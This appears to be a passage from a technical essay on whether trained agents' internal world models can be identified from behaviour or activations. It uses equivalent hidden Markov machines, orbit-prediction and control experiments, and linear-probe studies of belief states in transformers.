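Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit experiment failed because of its set-up. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with no indication that neighbouring symbols stood for neighbouring places. It never learned an accurate map of space, and without one it could hardly calculate distances. Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

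They then varied how many past positions the network could use. Given a long record, the network fitted an ellipse to the whole path and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done. Given only the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of the force, as in Newton's mechanics.

Both methods work for a planet that nothing disturbs. If a collision knocked the planet off course, a method based on the last two positions could predict the new path correctly once both positions came from it. A method that fitted a single ellipse to the whole record would still be using positions from the old orbit. As with the repair of B2, the mechanism matters when something outside the training data changes it. But the orbit experiments show that a failure to learn the mechanism doesn't prove that the data left it undetermined. Networks trained on the same kind of orbit data learned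 different internal models depending on how they received it.

### High scores with a poor model

Success at a task is even weaker evidence than accurate prediction. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) examined three systems that learn to control a simulated body using an explicit internal model. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learn from rewards, while LeWM first learns to predict and then plans. The tasks were simple, such as swinging a pole upright on a moving cart.

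They call a model faithful if it meets two conditions. First, predicting one step ahead inside the model must give the same result as letting the real environment take that step and then encoding the outcome. Second, different environment states must have different internal codes. To test the first condition, they had each model predict many steps ahead from a recorded series of actions, without further observations, and compared its predictions with the codes it computed from the real recording. A faithful model would score 100% no matter how many steps ahead it predicted.

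The table shows some of their results for the pole on the cart. "Image and velocities" means the system saw one picture at a time and also received the true speeds.

| System and input | Score 10 steps ahead | Score 30 steps ahead | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, full state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2, image and velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM, full state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
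| LeWM, image and velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

TD-MPC2 earned almost full reward even though its model's predictions were nearly useless 30 steps ahead (0.6 seconds of simulated time). Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that it may have learned shortcuts for the task, or that the parts of the network that choose and evaluate actions contained the information its model lacked. LeWM predicted well over the same period but scored badly, because swinging the pole up takes longer than 0.6 seconds.

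These results don't contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which requires competence at many goals, because each of these agents had only one task. The results also don't concern equivalent environments, because the models failed at predictions that the recordings could check. In a separate test, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider scrambled the state without losing information, and two layers of scrambling were enough to make LeWM fail. They present their findings as counterexamples from simple, deterministic environments and don't claim that all such models are unfaithful.

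A good score on the old task is therefore weak evidence that a trained agent will cope with a repair, because the agent may lack both the predictions and the kernel.

### Deciding whether the difference matters

In a particular case, the question depends on which changes are likely and whether the equivalent models disagree about them. For the two machines, we can compare mean busy times after several possible changes:

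| Change | Machine 1 | Machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| A power cut ends any busy job with chance 0.1 at each wait | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| B2 stays with chance 0.5 and ends with chance 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Jobs in B1 end instead of becoming B2 | 3.5 | 2.0 |

Power cuts alter the hidden dynamics of B1 and B2 equally. Every chance of remaining busy falls by a tenth, but the rule that links the machines still holds, so they remain equivalent. An engineer who expects only changes of this kind can ignore the difference between the machines.

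The choice of repair, however, does depend on the machine. If the engineer can make only one, repairing B2 is better on Machine 1, and stopping jobs from becoming slow is better on Machine 2. If the two machines are equally likely, repairing B2 gives an expected mean of 2.3 steps, against 2.75 for the other repair. An engineer who knew which machine it was would get a mean of 2.0 steps on either one. Knowing the machine therefore saves an expected 0.3 steps per job, and a sensor that identifies it isn't worth buying if it costs more than that saving is worth over the machine's lifetime.

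The comparison can mislead if it leaves out an equivalent model. In the equivalent machine whose jobs move in both directions between the busy states, the same repair to B2 lowers the mean to 2.67, which is outside the range between Machine 1 and Machine 2. An engineer who had considered only those two machines would have been too confident about the worst case.

If the repair is easy to try, the engineer doesn't need to settle the question first. After 40 jobs on a repaired machine, the average busy time is typically within 0.3 steps of its true mean, which is half the difference between 2.0 and 2.6. But the evidence has to come before a repair that nobody can undo, or a drug that may kill as many people as it saves.

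## Whether an agent's internals can settle what its behaviour cannot

Two programs can choose the same action in every situation and still work differently inside. Suppose one controller for the job machine stores Machine 1's kernel and another stores Machine 2's. Both keep track of the chances of B1 and B2, work out the same success probabilities and press the same buttons. But anyone who reads the source code can see which kernel each controller contains.

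Looking inside an agent may reveal information that its behaviour doesn't show, because many kinds of internal activity can produce the same policy. Pinductor's models, for example, are programs that a person can read. A trained neural network has no such readable model, only activations, the numbers that its units produce in response to an input. Researchers often search these with a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations plus a constant. They choose the weights so that the result matches some quantity, such as the chance that a job is in B2.

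### One probe for both machines

Take a job that has stayed busy for one further step. An agent that uses Machine 1's kernel puts the chance of B2 at 0.615, and one that uses Machine 2's puts it at 0.231. They still agree on the chance that the job stays busy at the next wait:

Machine 1: 0.385 × 0.5 + 0.615 × 0.8 = 0.685

Machine 2: 0.769 × 0.65 + 0.231 × 0.8 = 0.685

The linear rule that connects the machines also connects these belief states. While the display shows "busy", the chances of B1 and B2 add up to 1, so the rule reduces to

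chance of B2 in Machine 2 = 2 × (chance of B2 in Machine 1) − 1.

A probe for Machine 1's value therefore becomes a probe for Machine 2's if we double its output and subtract 1. Its errors double, but so does the spread of the values it has to match, so its R² is exactly the same. (The mean squared error is four times as large, which could mislead someone who compared the probes by that measure.)

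The predicted chance of staying busy is also a linear function of the belief, 0.5 + 0.3 × (chance of B2 in Machine 1). Probes for both machines would therefore score perfectly on a network that stored only this prediction and used neither kernel.

Linear probes can rule out some other encodings. A counter for the job's age rises by one at every step, but the belief state soon levels off and hardly changes after twenty further steps, so no linear function maps one to the other.

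### Belief states in trained networks

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) began the search for belief states in trained networks with *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained small transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences from hidden Markov models with three to five states. They then fitted linear probes to predict the correct belief state for each input from the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer adds to.

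One of their processes, Mess3, has three hidden states, so each belief state is a point in a triangle. The points that some history can reach form a fractal. Using the probe, the researchers found this fractal in a two-dimensional projection of 64 activations. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the probe mapped every input to the centre of the triangle.

In Mess3, however, belief states and next-symbol probabilities are linear functions of each other. The second main process emits two random bits and then a third that depends on both. Many of its 36 belief states give the same next-symbol prediction, so belief states can be distinguished from predictions. The distances between belief states matched the distances in the network's representation with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for next-symbol predictions. The network's activations therefore contained information about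 later symbols, although the probe recovered it only from all layers together.

Shai and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same data. They expect a network to learn beliefs over the states of a minimal one, but both of our machines are minimal, so minimality doesn't distinguish them. The data determine a space of predictions, but the corners that represent B1 and B2 can go in different places in it.

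Later work supports this reading. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained transformers and recurrent networks on Mess3 and on two processes that no finite hidden Markov model can generate. A finite set of predictive rules, some borrowed from the mathematics of quantum theory, describes these two processes. After a linear fit, the angles between the networks' representations matched those in the smallest such model with an R² of at least 0.99. I think this is good evidence that the networks learn predictive states, because two of the processes have no finite set of hidden states to have beliefs about. Comparison models that approximate each process using only the last three symbols scored between 0.36 and 0.88. But their predictions also differ from those of the smallest models, so the experiment didn't compare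 equivalent models.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for belief states in six existing language models. They prompted each with 20,000 symbols from each of 40 hidden Markov models, and the best probes reached an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. For Mess3, they state that no linear probe can show whether a model represents beliefs or next-symbol probabilities.

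They also tested whether a probe could take the activations produced by one process and decode the beliefs that a related process would assign to the same sequence. The probe tended to do better when the first process's beliefs linearly predicted the second's more accurately. For Machines 1 and 2 that prediction is perfect, so the test could not separate them. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) uses a shuffling test to rule out a probe flexible enough to fit any target. That test could not separate the two machines either, because shuffling breaks the link between beliefs and histories, and both machines' beliefs have that link.

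In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) come closest to comparing equivalent descriptions. They combined five independent hidden processes into a single stream of symbols. A network can predict this stream equally well by tracking all combinations of hidden states together, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or by tracking each process separately, which takes 5 × 2 = 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, so the network was tracking the processes separately. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports a similar result for interacting agents, with separate beliefs about each.

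This comparison works because computing joint probabilities requires multiplying the separate ones together, which a linear map can't do. Machines 1 and 2 need the same number of dimensions, and their belief states differ only by a linear map.

### Finding a quantity and showing that it matters

A probe can also find a quantity that has little effect on the network's output. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted an ordinary probe to the Mess3 network from 2024, and it decoded the belief states almost perfectly. They then shifted the activations by the amount that should have produced a different belief, but the network's predictions barely changed.

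Emneby and colleagues trace the problem to how such a probe's weights are calculated. Along each independent direction of variation, the weight is the covariance with the target divided by the variance of the activations. A direction in which the activations hardly vary can therefore get an enormous weight from a tiny covariance, even if the network doesn't use that direction. In the Mess3 network, one such direction held 91.5% of the probe's squared weight. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, gave a probe with about 40 times larger decoding error but about 110 times smaller intervention error. They recommend setting the penalty by the effect of interventions instead of by decoding accuracy.

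In the language models too, when Balcells and colleagues replaced the belief state at the last ten positions, the predictions moved towards those the new belief implied. Inserting random beliefs did not have this effect.

Suppose we try this on a network that operates one of our machines, to move it from the belief state after one busy step to the one after two. The chance of B2 has to rise from 0.615 to 0.719 for Machine 1, and from 0.231 to 0.438 for Machine 2. Machine 2's change is twice as large, but so are its probe's weights, so both probes give the same edit to the activations. If the edit works, the predicted chance of staying busy rises from 0.685 to 0.716, as both kernels imply.

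The kernels lead to different predictions only for belief states that no history produces. One such state is certainty about B1 in Machine 1, which has no valid counterpart in Machine 2. A researcher could push the network towards this state and see whether its predicted chance of staying busy falls to 0.5 or stops at 0.65, the lowest value that Machine 2 allows. But training never shaped the network's response to that state, and Emneby and colleagues cite earlier work warning that unnatural activations can produce misleading effects.

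### Choosing what to look for

Baltieri and colleagues argue that before asking whether an internal quantity is a belief state or a predictive state, we should ask what it is a state of. They define three models as reference targets for probes, and each groups together the histories that lead to the same predictions:

- the environment model predicts future observations for every possible sequence of actions;
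- the agent model predicts future actions for every possible sequence of observations;
- the joint model predicts the actions and observations that will actually occur.

If an operator always resets the machine as soon as a job has stayed busy for five further steps, the joint model needs only seven states, one for idle and six for the ages that occur. The environment model needs a state for every possible age. A probe that finds the seven states in the operator's network may therefore have found only a model of the operator's routine.

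In their theory, the joint model always determines how the environment responds to actions the agent might take, but not how it responds to other actions. They leave applications to trained networks for later work.

These targets would help a researcher distinguish an agent's knowledge of its environment from its knowledge of its own habits, but not choose between Machines 1 and 2. All three models depend only on observable actions and displays, so they are the same on both machines, and none has separate states for B1 and B2.

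### Which model the agent uses

The model an agent uses is distinct from the model that is true of its environment. Which model it uses is a fact about the agent that its internals could in principle reveal, although the agent may use neither kernel.

One kind of evidence is sparse structure, where separate parts of the network perform separate functions. Suppose a small network has one unit for each busy state and divides by the sum of the units' values when it makes a prediction. If the units follow Machine 1, each wait multiplies the first unit's value by 0.5 and the second's by 0.8. If they follow Machine 2, the first unit also feeds the second, which starts every job at zero.

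An experimenter could halve the first unit at the start of a job and leave the second unchanged. With Machine 1's code, the units go from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.25, 0.5), and the predicted chance of staying busy rises from 0.65 to 0.70. With Machine 2's code, they go from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0), and dividing by the total restores the original prediction of 0.65. This test succeeds where the earlier intervention fails because the network's units determine what stays fixed during the edit. If the network spreads its code over many units, the experimenter has to choose what to hold fixed, and that choice may determine the result.

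Even a clear result could have a simple explanation, because the rates 0.5 and 0.8 follow from the display alone and a network might keep two separately decaying numbers just because they are easy to learn. The 2026 experiment by Shai and colleagues shows that training can favour a format for this reason. When they added noise that made separate tracking less accurate, the networks still adopted it early in training and expanded into more dimensions only later.

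We could also give the agent new goals that depend on the hidden state. For example, we could tell it that someone has repaired B2, so that jobs there now stay with chance 0.5, and ask it to bet on whether a new job will stay busy at the next wait. An agent should put the chance at 0.5 if it reasons with Machine 1's kernel and at 0.65 if it reasons with Machine 2's. Lottery bets would reveal the difference, and consistent answers about several repairs would be good evidence that the agent has a particular kernel.

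However, an agent that has only operated the machine has no reason to understand what "B2" means. A language model could answer the question, but might draw on general knowledge about machines rather than whatever it uses to choose buttons. To connect its answers about repairs to its button presses, a researcher would have to edit one internal quantity and check that both change as the same kernel implies.

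### Which model is true

Suppose we establish that a trained agent uses Machine 1's kernel. If its training depended only on the display, we have still learned nothing about which machine it was trained on.

Training starts with weights drawn at random from the same distribution on both machines. The untrained agent's first button press therefore has the same distribution on both, and so does the result on the display. If the training signal depends only on the buttons and the display, the first update to the weights also has the same distribution. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so the final network, including its internals, has the same distribution on both machines.

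Now let an inspector examine the finished network by any method at all and name a machine. If the inspector says "Machine 1" with probability r for networks trained on Machine 1, the probability is also r for networks trained on Machine 2. With the two machines equally likely, the chance of a correct answer is

½ × r + ½ × (1 − r) = ½.

If 70% of networks trained on Machine 1 use Machine 1's kernel, then 70% of networks trained on Machine 2 will also use Machine 1's kernel. The preference comes from the training method, so an engineer who gave Machine 1 a probability of 0.6 before the inspection should still give it 0.6 afterwards.

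The argument fails if the agent was trained on something besides the display, such as feedback on hidden-state goals or, for a language model, a maintenance manual. But the inspector would need to know that the agent had such a source, and a kernel learned from a manual can be wrong if the manual is.
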